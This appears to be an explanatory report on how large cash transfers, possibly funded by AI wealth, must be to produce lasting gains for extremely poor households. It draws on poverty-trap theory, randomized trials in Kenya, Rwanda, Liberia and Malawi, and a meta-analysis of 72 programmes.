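# How Large AI-Funded Cash Transfers Must Be to Change Lives in Low-Income Economies

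## Cash transfers, poverty lines and the meaning of a lasting gain

A cash transfer is money that a government, charity or aid agency gives directly to a person or household, with no repayment required. Some programmes attach conditions, typically that children attend school or visit a clinic. Unconditional transfers place no requirements on what recipients do or how they spend the money. *Cash Transfers*, a research review by Niehaus and Suri (2024), estimates that transfers of both kinds have reached up to 1.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. Delivery has become much easier. During the pandemic, Togo paid a quarter of its adults, choosing them from records of their phone use and enrolling them over the phone. However, Niehaus and Suri list the right size for a payment among the field's open problems.

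### The extremely poor

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. About 800 million people were below that line in 2025, roughly two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *End of extreme poverty*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026). The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates 811 million for 2026, or one person in ten, a share that has not changed since 2019. These counts are uncertain. In September the World Bank (2026) lowered its estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million people, mostly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation.

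The Bank set the line by converting the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency, taking the median, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounding it to $3.00. Before June 2025 the line was $2.15. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) attributes about 35 cents of the rise to new price data, and most of the rest to countries that had measured household consumption better and raised their own lines to match. The update added about 125 million people to the 2022 count without making anyone poorer, so cost estimates that use the old line are not comparable with those that use the new one.

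Most of the extremely poor live well below $3.00 a day. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, their average consumption is $1.95 a day, down over the past decade, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide. Nearly three quarters live in rural areas and 46 percent are children under 15, according to 2023 data in the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* A payment to a poor household therefore usually goes to a farming family in which the children may outnumber the earners. Niehaus and Suri point out that many households in a single community climb out of extreme poverty, or drop into it, within a year.

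### Shrinking aid and AI money

Governments have long been the main outside funders of help for these households, and they are cutting back. Official aid from the main donor countries was $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to the European Commission's *OECD Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 23.1 percent less than in 2024 in real terms, the largest yearly fall on record and a loss of roughly $52 billion. A June policy brief from the OECD (2026), the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles these statistics, puts the fall slightly higher, at 23.3 percent. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, accounting for three quarters of the drop, and Germany became the largest donor for the first time, according to IISD's *ODA in historic decline*. In April the OECD (2026) projected a further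 decline of 5.8 percent for 2026. Only a small part of this aid reached households as cash. Much of it paid for health care, food, loans to governments and the cost of hosting refugees in the donor countries.

Artificial intelligence could become a new source of funds for cash transfers. Founders and employees of AI companies have pledged large shareholdings to charity, and governments could tax the industry's earnings. These sums could be far larger than the budget of any past cash programme. Kharas and colleagues estimate that ending extreme poverty with cash would take about 0.3 percent of world GDP a year. But share prices fluctuate, so a donor who promises ten years of monthly payments may have a much smaller fund by year four. The dollars must also be exchanged for local currencies such as shillings or francs, and nobody has tested at national scale how a sustained inflow of that kind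 affects a poor country's currency.

### Nominal dollars and PPP dollars

The size of a cash transfer can be stated in nominal dollars or purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars. Nominal dollars are what the donor pays at the market exchange rate. PPP dollars adjust for local prices, so one PPP dollar buys about as much in any country as one dollar buys in the United States. The two amounts differ widely in poor countries, mainly because services that can't be traded across borders, such as haircuts and bus rides, cost less there, as the World Bank explains.

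In the mid-2010s, Dennis Egger and colleagues ran a large trial in Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave each recipient household 87,000 Kenyan shillings. At the market rate of about 87 shillings to the dollar, each payment cost the donor $1,000. But 46.5 shillings bought in Kenya roughly what a dollar bought in the United States, so each payment was worth $1,871 PPP (87,000 / 46.5). By the same conversion, a Kenyan living exactly at the $3.00 line would spend about $1.60 a day at the market rate.

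A budget is best measured in nominal dollars and a household's standard of living in PPP dollars. Comparing a nominal budget directly with a PPP poverty line makes raising households to that line look almost twice as expensive as it is in a country with Kenya's prices. The base year matters less, but switching from 2017 to 2021 PPPs still raised measured incomes in low-income countries by about 21 percent, so a PPP figure from an older trial is only roughly comparable with the current line.

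### Lump sums and streams

A lump sum arrives all at once or in a few instalments close together. The Kenyan households' transfer counts as a lump sum, though it came in three parts over about eight months. A stream is a series of small payments at regular intervals, and most government programmes pay this way. It helps to separate ongoing streams from completed streams, whose payments have stopped. If a survey finds a family eating better in month 20 of a 24-month stream, the extra food may just reflect that month's payment.

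A 2025 meta-study by Crosta and colleagues of 72 programmes in 34 countries, summarised by Kharas and colleagues, found that recipients consume more of a stream of payments and invest more of a lump sum. The choice would hardly matter to families with a safe savings account and a fair lender nearby, since they could save up the small payments or borrow against them, but very poor families rarely have either.

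### How a trial measures the effect

Families who get cash may do better the next year for reasons unrelated to the money, such as a good rainy season. To isolate the effect of the cash, researchers running a randomized trial list and survey the households that qualify, then choose by lottery which ones get the money. The others form the comparison group. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar on average in land, health, ambition and everything else, including traits a survey might miss. Interviewers return to both groups months or years later, and the difference in average consumption, income or assets is the estimated effect of the cash. Every estimate has a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of households grows.

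That margin makes it especially hard to compare payment sizes. Suppose that doubling a payment raises its effect only 1.6 times. Each dollar of the bigger payment then does a fifth less good, which any funder would want to know. The sample a trial needs grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting a gap of one fifth takes about 25 times as many households as detecting that the smaller payment had any effect. Niehaus and Suri use this calculation to explain why so few trials settle the matter. Trials that find "no significant difference" between two payment sizes have often been too small to detect one.

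It also matters whether the lottery picks households or whole villages. If it picks households within a village, a recipient may hire a carpenter from the comparison group, whose income then rises because of the transfer. Such spillovers, meaning effects on people who got no money, may be too small per neighbour to distort the comparison, but the total can be large because there are many neighbours. To measure the total, researchers hold the lottery among whole villages and survey everyone, including families that never qualified.

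Niehaus and Suri found 315 completed experimental evaluations of cash transfers, a large number for development economics, but the studies are unevenly distributed across countries. Kenya's share of the studies is ten times its share of the population of low- and middle-income countries, while India has 21 percent of that population and 1.6 percent of the studies. Some leading researchers also have a stake in cash transfers: Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, and Faye is its chief executive. Random assignment protects the estimates from much of the bias this could introduce, but it doesn't ensure that a result from western Kenya would hold in Niger.

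### Three yardsticks for the size of a payment

Dollars per household is the simplest yardstick and the one a budget needs. For the Kenyan payment it reads $1,000 nominal, or $1,871 PPP.

The second yardstick is the payment as a share of the household's annual consumption, which reflects how large the money feels to recipients. The Kenyan payment was about 75 percent of a year's consumption, so recipient households must have been living on about $2,500 PPP a year. A family of five living on the worldwide average for the extremely poor, $1.95 a day each, consumes about $3,560 PPP a year, so the same $1,871 would cover only about half a year's consumption. When the money is paid in installments, the share has to be stated with the period it covers. Spread over two years, $1,000 would come to about $42 a month, a little over a third of the Kenyan households' consumption during that time.

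The third yardstick, share of local GDP, compares the total money entering an area with everything the area produces in a year. In the Kenyan villages that received transfers, the inflow was about 15 percent of local GDP. This figure depends on how many households are paid as well as how much each one gets. Roughly a third of households in those villages qualified. If the donor had paid the same amount per household to only one household in a hundred, the inflow would have been under half a percent of local GDP, too little to move prices or wages. This yardstick therefore bears on a transfer's effects on the local market, while the first two bear on its effects within households.

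### Relief and lasting gains

A lasting gain is a difference between recipients and a comparison group that surveys can still measure two years or more after the last payment. Relief is improvement that occurs during the payments and ends when they do. Ongoing payments can keep people out of hunger for decades, but nobody can tell whether they have produced a lasting gain until they stop.

The average extremely poor person is $1.05 a day short of the poverty line, so a family of five is short by about $1,900 PPP a year, almost exactly the size of the Kenyan payment. If the family spent the payment on daily needs, it could live at the poverty line for one year. If it instead put all of the money into something that earned 20 percent a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would receive about $375 a year for as long as the investment held up. That would raise its consumption by about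 a tenth but leave it in extreme poverty.

The two-year mark is a convention, and a gain that lasts that long can mean several things. A family with nowhere safe to keep money may buy goats as savings and sell them one by one. After two years it will own more than its neighbours, although its earning power has not changed. Niehaus and Suri warn that researchers cannot yet tell this kind of saving from real investment. Higher income or consumption is therefore better evidence of a lasting gain than a bigger herd. The gap between recipients and the comparison group can also close because the others have caught up, in which case the recipients reached the same level some years earlier and lost nothing.

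Relief is worth paying for even if it has no lasting effect. When a breadwinner falls ill, a small regular payment can determine whether the children eat that month. In a randomized trial in Zambia, cash transfers reduced the harm that bad weather did to families' food spending and calorie intake. In Kenya, households on a long-term basic income went less hungry in the first months of the pandemic than households without one, even though they had started more businesses and so lost more business revenue. Families with no adult able to work may have little use for a goat or a shop, so relief may be the entire purpose of their transfers.

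A funder with a fixed budget faces a trade-off between relief and lasting gains. For relief, modest payments to many people work best, timed for the hungry season or the month when school fees are due. A lasting gain may require a single payment large enough to buy something that earns income, which means fewer recipients. The aim can also affect which households to choose. Johannes Haushofer and colleagues compared how deprived Kenyan households were with how much a transfer changed their lives, and found that some families gained far more than others that were equally poor. The poorest households are therefore not always the ones that would gain most from a large payment, and a funder who selects only one group will miss some of the other.

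## Theory: why the size and timing of a payment could matter

Whether a household needs one large payment to make a lasting gain depends on what it can do with several small ones. Economists model this in three main ways. In the smoothing model, households can easily save and borrow. In the lumpy-purchase model, they have trouble doing either, and investments come only in large units. The threshold model adds a level of wealth below which households keep falling back into poverty.

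### Smoothing

Suppose a family can save and borrow at 5 percent a year above inflation and wants a steady standard of living. If it receives $1,000, it banks the money and spends the $50 of interest each year, indefinitely. If the donor instead pays $44 a month for two years, which is worth the same at that interest rate, the family spends about $4 of each payment and saves the other $40. After two years it has $1,000 in the bank, and its spending is still up by $50 a year. Niehaus and Suri point out that such a household can turn any schedule of payments into any other of equal value.

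The size of the payment doesn't change the gain per dollar either, since each dollar adds about five cents a year to consumption whether the payment is $100 or $10,000.

*Intervention Size and Persistence* (Kondylis and Loeser 2021) models households that can't borrow and don't know what they will earn next year, but can invest any amount at a constant rate of return. The poorest spend nearly all of a small payment at once because their needs are urgent. As the payment grows, they spend a smaller share immediately and invest a larger one. Suppose a family spends $80 of a $100 payment and $600 of a $1,000 payment, and earns 20 percent on the rest. A year later it has $24 from the small payment and $480 from the large one, or 24 and 48 cents per dollar received. The larger payment has the bigger later effect per dollar, even though the model includes no large purchase to save for, such as a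 cow, and no threshold that households must cross.

### Lumpy purchases

A cow, a metal roof or the opening stock of a shop has a minimum price, and a family with nowhere safe to keep money may never save enough to buy one. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) built a model of this problem in *Universal Basic Income* to interpret their basic income trial in Kenya. In the model, nobody can borrow, and ordinary savings lose a tenth of their value each period. Some households can start a business that requires one up-front payment and then earns 20 percent a period on any further money invested. The simulated household starts with $1,432 PPP and has an income of $210 a month, the averages in the trial's comparison group.

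The researchers gave this household either $3,000 at once, a short stream of payments worth the same amount, or a much longer stream with the same monthly payments. When the business cost $2,900 to start, the household with the lump sum started it immediately, and the one with the long stream saved up and started it later. The household with the short stream never started it, because by the time it could have saved enough, the payments would have been about to end, leaving it little to put into the business afterwards. Saving quickly would also have meant eating less while the savings lost value. So it spent more than the long-stream household in the early months and less later.

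These results depend on the price of the investment. When the researchers cut it from $2,900 to $1,450, all three households invested at once, but they could nearly have paid that much from what they already owned. When the researchers restored the $2,900 price and doubled every payment, all three again invested, though the two on streams did so a little later. A stream of payments can therefore lead to the same investment as a lump sum if it is large enough or lasts long enough.

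A long stream of promised payments has other advantages that this simulation leaves out. Recipients may be able to borrow against it. They can risk money on a shop because they know they will still have money for food, and they can expect their neighbours to have money to spend there. They can also join a savings club, in which, say, ten members each put in $30 a month and take turns collecting the $300. People in the Kenyan villages often told the researchers that they used such clubs to turn small payments into larger sums.

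In this model, a payment has the largest effect per dollar when it is just enough to make the purchase possible. Suppose a cow costs $500 and earns $100 a year. A $400 payment alone can't buy the cow and may have no lasting effect. A $500 payment earns 20 cents a year per dollar, while a $900 payment, which still buys only one cow, earns about 11 cents. A family that has already saved $100 could buy the cow with a $400 payment.

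### What $1,000 adds each year

Most families spend part of a transfer and invest part. Suppose a family receives $1,000, spends $600 on food, school fees and debts, and invests the other $400 in an asset that earns 20 percent a year. Its income rises by $80 a year for as long as the asset lasts. The share invested and the rate of return are illustrative, and modestly lower values would reduce the gain a good deal.

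| What happens to the $400 investment | Extra income a year |
|---|---|
| Earns 20%, never wears out | $80 |
| Earns 20%, and the family gives a quarter of the income to relatives | $60 |
| Earns 10%, never wears out | $40 |
| Earns 20%, and the family replaces the 10% that wears out each year | $40 |
| Same, and the family gives a quarter of what remains to relatives | $30 |
| Earns 10%, and the family replaces the 10% that wears out each year | $0 |

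If the family in the first row spends the whole $80 and lets the asset wear out at 10 percent a year, that income falls to about $52 in the fifth year and $31 in the tenth. A survey at two years would still find most of the gain.

When recipients share money with relatives, they have less for themselves, but the money stays in the village. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, discuss this sharing as a kind of social tax. It insures people who have no other insurance, but it also weakens their incentive to invest, because others will claim part of the proceeds. The tax can be small, as in the Kenyan basic income trial, where the extra money households sent to others was only 1 or 2 percent of what they received.

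Even the $80 is only about eight cents PPP per person per day for a family of five at Kenyan prices, while the average shortfall is $1.05. Closing that gap with investment income alone would take a payment of about $12,800 per family, assuming the same rates and no wear and tear. A much smaller payment could close it only if the family's wealth kept growing afterwards.

### The S-shaped curve

A household's assets next year equal its assets this year plus what it produces, minus what it consumes and what wears out. A graph can show this relationship as a curve, with this year's assets on the horizontal axis and next year's on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. The household's assets grow where its curve is above the diagonal and shrink where it is below.

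If each additional asset earns less than the one before, the curve flattens as it rises and crosses the diagonal once. A household that starts above or below this crossing drifts towards it, so the effect of a gift of any size eventually fades. The crossing may be at a very low level for someone in poor health or with poor land. *Poverty Traps* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) argues that people in this position need regular support, and that large one-off transfers make sense where a household could settle at either a low or a high level.

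Two such levels exist if returns rise steeply over some range. The curve then bends into an S and crosses the diagonal three times. The lowest and highest crossings are stable, because a household that moves slightly away from either one drifts back. The middle crossing, the asset threshold, is unstable. A household exactly on it would stay there, but a small loss would send it toward the lowest crossing and a small gain toward the highest.

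Suppose the threshold is $1,000 and a household's distance from it widens by 30 percent a year. Two families each own $200. One receives $750, bringing it to $950, and the other receives $850, bringing it to $1,050. After two years they have about $915 and $1,085. Both look like successes next to a comparison family that still has $200, and a survey could easily miss the difference between them. After eight years, because of the $100 difference in their payments, the first family is down to about $590 and still falling, while the second has passed $1,400. A two-year follow-up, the usual minimum for calling a gain lasting, therefore can't establish that a household has escaped.

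Cattle herding in rural Ethiopia is the clearest physical case of a threshold. Bandiera and colleagues describe a study that followed 55 herding households for 17 years and put the threshold at 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd with which a family can move to better pasture each season. The sample is small, but other research has found families protecting their animals as if a threshold mattered. When poor rains cut incomes in Burkina Faso, households with few assets replaced only 2 to 4 percent of the loss by selling livestock, while richer households replaced 53 to 94 percent. The poorer families ate less and kept their animals.

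Only some households below a threshold are stuck there. In *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, Jee combined data from 27 trials of cash and asset transfers in 17 countries. He found signs of a trap in 60 percent of the studies, but on average only about a quarter of households within a study were caught in one. Of the rest, some were productive enough to escape poverty from any starting point, or cut their spending to save for a cow themselves. Others were so unproductive that they would fall back into poverty after a transfer of any size. The size of a one-off payment makes a permanent difference mainly to the households caught in a trap.

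### Telling the models apart

The natural test is to give households payments of different sizes and compare the effect per dollar some years later. If households simply spread the money over time, the effect per dollar stays the same as payments grow. It falls if they fund the best uses first and each further investment earns less. It rises if a larger payment lets more families afford a large purchase or cross some other threshold.

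Kondylis and Loeser showed that the effect per dollar is a weak test for a poverty trap. In their model, this effect can rise with payment size even without a threshold, because people invest a larger share of a larger payment. With a threshold, it can rise or fall, depending on how far below the threshold families start. Suppose that of 100 families, 60 need $500 to cross and 10 need $1,000. Giving every family $500 gets 1.2 families across per $1,000 spent, while giving each $1,000 gets only 0.7 across. If instead 10 families need $500 and 60 need $1,000, the smaller payments get 0.2 across per $1,000 and the larger ones 0.7. A trap can therefore exist even when the effect per dollar falls, and its existence alone doesn't justify larger payments.

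Asset growth after the payment is better evidence of whether a threshold exists. In *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?*, Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave poor families in Egypt either a full package of assets and support or roughly half of it, and measured how much their assets grew from the day after the handover. If a threshold lay between the two amounts, assets should have grown more among families given the full package. They didn't, and the half package did at least as well per dollar. This is evidence against a threshold in that range for the average family, but there could still be one below the half package or above the full one.

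Surveys that only follow families over time are even harder to interpret because they pool different kinds of people, as Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why do people stay poor?* If capable families accumulate wealth from any starting point, less capable families always lose it, and the less capable are more common among the poor, the average curve looks like an S even though nobody faces a threshold. If capable families dominate the average, they can hide a real trap that holds others. Random transfers avoid this problem because researchers can test whether families who received one stay ahead of similar families who didn't. Karlan and colleagues note that a true trap would leave no households near the threshold to observe without large shocks, which transfers can provide.

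Pooling many trials makes traps even harder to detect. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, the meta-study that compared streams with lump sums, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) found effects roughly proportional to payment size. They call this a weak test for traps because the threshold may differ between places or households.

### Returns and thresholds differ by place

These models show which quantities matter, but economists have to measure them in each place. The return on a shop depends on how many customers have money, and the return on a cow depends on pasture, disease and the price of milk. Assaad and colleagues note that grants to small firms have earned high average returns in some settings, with large differences between recipients. Investments also take different amounts of time to earn money. Niehaus and Suri observe that a motorcycle earns money quickly, while coffee or cocoa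 trees take several years and schooling pays off over a working life. A survey at 18 months would make the motorcycle look like the better investment, whatever the trees later earned.

Thresholds vary with local prices. Jee's threshold estimates are about 12 percent above the price of a cow in Bangladesh and 26 percent above the price of a metal roof in Kenya, and an earlier, disputed estimate for Bangladesh was also close to the price of a cow. But an expensive cow need not create a threshold if families can start with something smaller. In the Egyptian trial, a cow cost about five times the value of the half package, and most families chose sheep or goats. Forty months later, both groups owned more cattle and buffalo than the comparison group, although the programme had not given out either animal.

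Economic growth can also remove a threshold by raising everyone's returns until even the poorest can build wealth. A study of 7,500 rural Indian households over some 30 years, reviewed by Bandiera and colleagues, found no poverty trap, either in the stagnant 1970s or in the growth that followed. But upper-caste households converged on about three times the wealth of disadvantaged castes, so a one-off payment would close that gap only for a time.

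Small packages have also done worse in countries other than Egypt. *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), covers a trial in rural Ethiopia of a cheaper programme with a smaller cash transfer and lighter support. Savings and livestock income rose modestly, but consumption and food security showed no sustained improvement. The institute suggests that such programmes may be too small to lift extremely poor households out of poverty, particularly in places prone to shocks.

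## Experiments that varied the size of the payment

The direct way to learn whether larger payments do more per dollar is to randomly assign how much each family gets. Of the 72 programmes that Crosta and colleagues reviewed, five did this, one each in Kenya, Liberia and Malawi and two in Rwanda. The results differed by country. In Kenya and Rwanda, larger payments raised a family's consumption by more than smaller ones did, but by less per dollar. In Malawi, larger payments did several times more per dollar, and in Liberia the middle amount did best.

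### Kenya

The earliest of the five experiments used GiveDirectly's programme in Rarieda, a district in western Kenya, soon after the charity began work in the country. The researchers picked 120 villages and chose 60 by lottery to take part. Families qualified if their home had a thatched roof. In those 60 villages, a second lottery selected 503 families to receive cash and left 505 as a comparison group.

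GiveDirectly promised each of the 503 families $404 PPP, about $300 at the market rate. In January 2012 it told 137 of them, chosen at random, that they would get another $1,121 PPP in seven monthly instalments, for a total of $1,525 PPP, or $1,000 at the market rate. These families might have planned differently if they had known the full amount from the start.

Interviewers returned between August and December 2012, on average about four months after the last payment. Across both payment sizes, recipients spent $36 PPP more a month on food and other everyday goods than the comparison group, which spent $158. Recipients also owned $302 PPP more in assets. Their monthly revenue from farms and small businesses was $16 higher, but their costs were $13 higher, and the researchers found no change in profits.

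The small payment raised monthly spending by $30 and the large one by $51, so a payment 3.8 times as large had 1.7 times the effect on spending. The large payment increased assets about twice as much as the small one. Recipients of large payments also scored better on an index of psychological well-being, but their profits were no higher. Four months is too soon to tell much about lasting gains.

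Metal roofs offer a test of the lumpy-purchase model because a roof cost about $669 PPP, more than the whole of the small payment. A roof saved a family roughly $101 a year in thatch and repairs, a return of 15 percent. The trial's averages imply that the small payment raised the share of families with a metal roof by about 18 percentage points and the large one by about 41, so the small payment produced more roofs per dollar. The price therefore did not shut out the families with small payments. Those who bought a roof must have found the other $265 or so themselves, from savings, relatives or the sale of something.

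The researchers also varied the timing of the small payment. Of the families who got only the $404, 173 received it in nine monthly instalments and 193 received almost all of it at once. The families paid at once ended up with $92 PPP more in assets and were 12 percentage points more likely to have a metal roof. The families paid monthly had better food security, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they had been ahead by almost that much before the payments began. The researchers adjusted for this earlier difference, but neither the food nor the asset difference stayed statistically significant once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

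The large payment cost less to deliver per dollar transferred. GiveDirectly spent about $50 to find and enrol a household, whatever the size of the payment, and currency exchange and other fees added 6.3 percent of the transfer. Delivering $300 therefore cost $69, or 23 percent of the transfer, and delivering $1,000 cost $113, or 11 percent. For every dollar the charity spent, families received 81 cents with the small payment and 90 cents with the large one. That advantage is too small to make up for a large payment doing only half as much per dollar.

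Haushofer (2019), one of the economists who ran the trial, used its data to look for a psychological poverty trap. If poverty makes people unhappy and unhappy people earn less, each could keep the other in place. For that to happen, a 1 percent rise in income must, over some range, improve well-being enough to raise income by more than another 1 percent. In several of his estimates, well-being rose about in proportion to income, especially with the larger payment, which makes the first link, from income to well-being, plausible. For the second link, from well-being to earnings, he relied on other studies, and profits didn't rise in the trial itself.

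### Two trials in Rwanda

Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin designed two trials in Rwanda to test whether aid programmes help people more than giving them the same amount in cash. Because a programme's exact cost per household isn't known until it ends, they gave families a range of cash amounts around the expected cost, then used the results to estimate the effect of a transfer equal to the true cost. They gave other families a much larger sum, so both trials also tested the effect of payment size.

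McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023), in *Cash versus Kind*, compared cash with Gikuriro, a Catholic Relief Services child nutrition programme that combined farm training, nutrition lessons, savings groups and hygiene education. The trial covered 248 villages and enrolled households that the government classed as poor and that included a pregnant woman or a child under five. Thirteen months after the first survey, neither Gikuriro nor a cash transfer costing the same, $124 per household, measurably changed the main child outcomes. The cash did more for consumption than Gikuriro, and families used it to pay off debts and buy assets. A transfer costing $517 improved consumption and diets, reduced child deaths and raised children's height, weight and arm circumference by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

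The result is equally consistent with children growing better only above some minimum payment and with growth rising in proportion to the money. If growth were proportional, a $124 transfer would add about 0.024 standard deviations, which a trial of this size would almost certainly miss. The comparison group got its own programme immediately after the survey, so researchers could not track the gains any further.

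The second trial enrolled poor, underemployed young people. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (McIntosh and Zeitlin 2022) found that a job-training programme funded by the US government increased working hours, assets, savings and well-being. Cash of equal cost improved all of these, as well as consumption, income and wealth. When they registered the trial under the same title, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2019) explained that they had set the largest payment at the size they expected to be most cost-effective. If returns diminish, small payments waste money on the fixed cost of enrolment and very large ones waste it on less valuable uses, so the best size is somewhere in between.

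In this trial the largest payment was 2.4 times the smallest and raised consumption 1.8 times as much. According to Crosta and colleagues, the second-smallest payment was 29 percent larger than the smallest but had 7.5 times the effect on assets, and the two larger payments had similar effects to the second-smallest. This jump could reflect a threshold just above the smallest payment, but consumption did not jump at the same point, and the smallest payment's effect on assets may have looked tiny by chance.

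### Liberia and Malawi

Shilpa Aggarwal and colleagues worked with GiveDirectly in Malawi and Liberia to test three payment sizes, with the larger two being two and three times the smallest. In Malawi, about 22 months after the last payment, the middle sum had raised consumption 5.9 times as much as the smallest, and the largest had raised it 11.9 times as much. In Liberia, at about 20 months, the middle lump sum had raised consumption 10.6 times as much as the smallest, but the largest only 7.9 times as much.

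Taken at face value, the Malawian figures are the best evidence in any of the five trials that larger payments do more per dollar. But the comparison needs some caution, because a ratio of two uncertain numbers is unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose the smallest payment really adds $10 a month to consumption, and a trial of this size can be off by $8 either way. If the estimate is $2, a larger payment that adds $24 will look twelve times as effective when it is really 2.4 times as effective. Some families in the Liberian trial received the same three sums as a series of payments, which provides another check. Five months after those payments ended, the largest total had raised consumption by only 2.2 times as much as the smallest, which is less than proportional.

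### The sums side by side

To make the five trials comparable, the table uses PPP dollars at 2010 prices, as Crosta and colleagues do, so the Kenyan sums of $404 and $1,525 become $384 and $1,449. The third column divides each sum by about $1,800, the amount the Kenyan comparison families spent in a year on everything except durable goods. It therefore shows each payment as a share of the budget of a family as poor as those in Rarieda. The same payment would be a smaller share of a better-off family's budget.

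The last column is the consumption gain per dollar from the largest lump sum divided by the gain per dollar from the smallest. A value of 1 means the gain was proportional to the size of the payment. For Kenya, where the large payment combined a lump sum with instalments, the ratio is based on the total amount of each payment.

| Trial (people or households at the start) | Sums compared, PPP dollars | Share of a year's spending | Months from last payment to survey | Gain per dollar, largest against smallest |
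|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (1,008) | 384; 1,449 | 21%; 81% | about 4 | 0.61 |
| Rwanda, child nutrition (2,017) | 204; 1,341 | 11%; 75% | 12 | 0.66 |
| Rwanda, young people (1,848) | 801; 1,035; 1,265; 1,890 | 45%; 58%; 70%; 105% | 12 | 0.76 |
| Liberia (1,220) | 422; 845; 1,267 | 23%; 47%; 71% | about 20 | 2.62 |
| Malawi (1,378) | 557; 1,115; 1,672 | 31%; 62%; 93% | about 22 | 3.96 |

The three trials with values below 1 surveyed people within a year of the last payment, and the two with values above 1 waited longer. This could mean that large payments take time to pay off, for example if families put the money into livestock or trees. But a second survey of the same Kenyan families, about two years after the last payment, found that the ratio had dropped to 0.23. Differences between countries, crops and samples could explain the pattern just as well.

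### Pooling 72 programmes

A single trial with a few hundred families per payment size can't settle the question, so Crosta and colleagues combined the results of many trials. They screened nearly 7,000 records and kept 115 studies, which cover the 72 programmes. They included only randomized trials of unconditional cash without costly extras such as training or coaching. The median programme had paid $409 PPP in total by the time of the survey, again in 2010 prices.

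Their Bayesian model has two layers. In the first, each trial has a true effect per $100, θ, which nobody observes directly. The published estimate is θ plus random error, and the trial's standard error indicates how large that error is likely to be. In the second layer, the true effects themselves vary around an average that depends on the type of programme:

θ ~ N(Xβ, σ²)

X lists a programme's features, such as whether it paid a lump sum; β measures how much each feature matters; and σ measures how much programmes differ for reasons the features don't capture. The model starts from a vague assumption that each β is near zero and updates it with the data. It pulls the estimate for a small trial with an extreme result strongly towards the average for similar programmes, while the estimate for a large, precise trial stays close to that trial's own result. This suits evidence like the Liberian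 ratios, which may be due in good part to chance.

The model gives these average effects for every $100 that families had received by the time of the survey:

| Outcome | All programmes | Lump sums | Completed streams | Ongoing streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly household consumption | $3.3 | $2.5 | $3.1 | $4.2 |
| Monthly income | $1.4 | $1.2 | $0.8 | $1.4 |
| Value of assets owned | $19.6 | $21.7 | $26.0 | $1.6 |

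The $1.6 for ongoing streams is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All the averages have wide margins of error. For lump sums, the 95 percent interval for consumption runs from $1.5 to $3.4 a month. A few very successful programmes also pull the averages up. When Crosta and colleagues allowed for this, the median programme's effect was about a fifth smaller than the average.

On these figures, a family that received a $1,000 PPP lump sum would be consuming $25 a month more when interviewed again, typically one to two years later. Its income would be $12 a month higher and its assets $217 higher. For a family of five, the extra consumption is about 16 cents per person per day, or roughly 20 cents in 2021 prices, which would close about a fifth of the average gap to the $3.00 line.

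Consumption rose by about twice as much as income. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since many surveys recorded income from only one person or one source. The rest may come from families spending what they had saved from the transfer, in which case that part of the gain won't last. If the whole consumption gain of $2.5 a month per $100 transferred came from investment income, the return would be about 30 percent a year.

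It is unclear whether the gains fade over time. For lump sums, the average consumption gain was $3.1 per $100 in surveys within 18 months of the first payment and $1.7 in later surveys, but the margins of error overlap. A second version of the model, which fits a smooth curve through time, gives almost the same gain at 12 and 24 months. Only two of the 41 lump-sum estimates come from surveys more than three years after the first payment.

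Crosta and colleagues estimate that a $100 lump sum raises a family's consumption by a total of $101.5 over the first four years, with an interval from $20 to $186 and future gains discounted at 5 percent a year. On average, a family consumes about as much extra as it received and still owns some additional assets at the end. In an article for Ideas for India, the same team added administrative costs of 24 percent, which lowered the benefit to about 80 cents per dollar spent. They noted that this leaves out the assets, any reduction in deaths and the gains to neighbours.

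Some features of the programmes were associated with differences much larger than any effect of size. Programmes that paid women raised consumption by $4.6 a month per $100, compared with $2.5 for programmes that didn't target either sex. Programmes aimed at women were also more likely to pay in streams, so the effects of the two features are hard to separate. Cash raised income by $4.8 a month per $100 outside rural areas but by only $0.9 in rural ones, perhaps because urban programmes more often chose people who already ran businesses. The country's poverty rate and average income made almost no difference.

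### Close to proportional

To test for the effect of size, Crosta and colleagues added the amount transferred to the list of features. Because the outcome is measured per $100, a coefficient of zero means that the gain is proportional to the payment, and a positive one means that larger payments do more per dollar. For lump sums, the coefficient for consumption was 0.01, and the predicted gain was $2.4 a month per $100 for payments of $204, $408 and $1,313. The predicted gain in assets rose slightly over the same range, from $19.1 to $22.8 per $100.

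For completed streams, the predicted consumption gain per $100 fell from $4.2 for the smaller totals to $2.3 for the larger ones, and the gain in assets fell from about $45 to $25. These estimates are much less certain, because the asset figures come from only four programmes and the intervals for both trends include zero.

Even for lump sums, the finding is less exact than the three identical estimates make it seem. The interval around the $2.4 runs from $1.0 to $3.8 for the small payment and from $1.5 to $3.4 for the large one, so the gain per dollar could still rise or fall moderately with the size of the payment. The pooled evidence does rule out some extremes. It would be hard to reconcile with lump sums of $400 usually achieving nothing and lump sums of $1,300 usually transforming a family's life.

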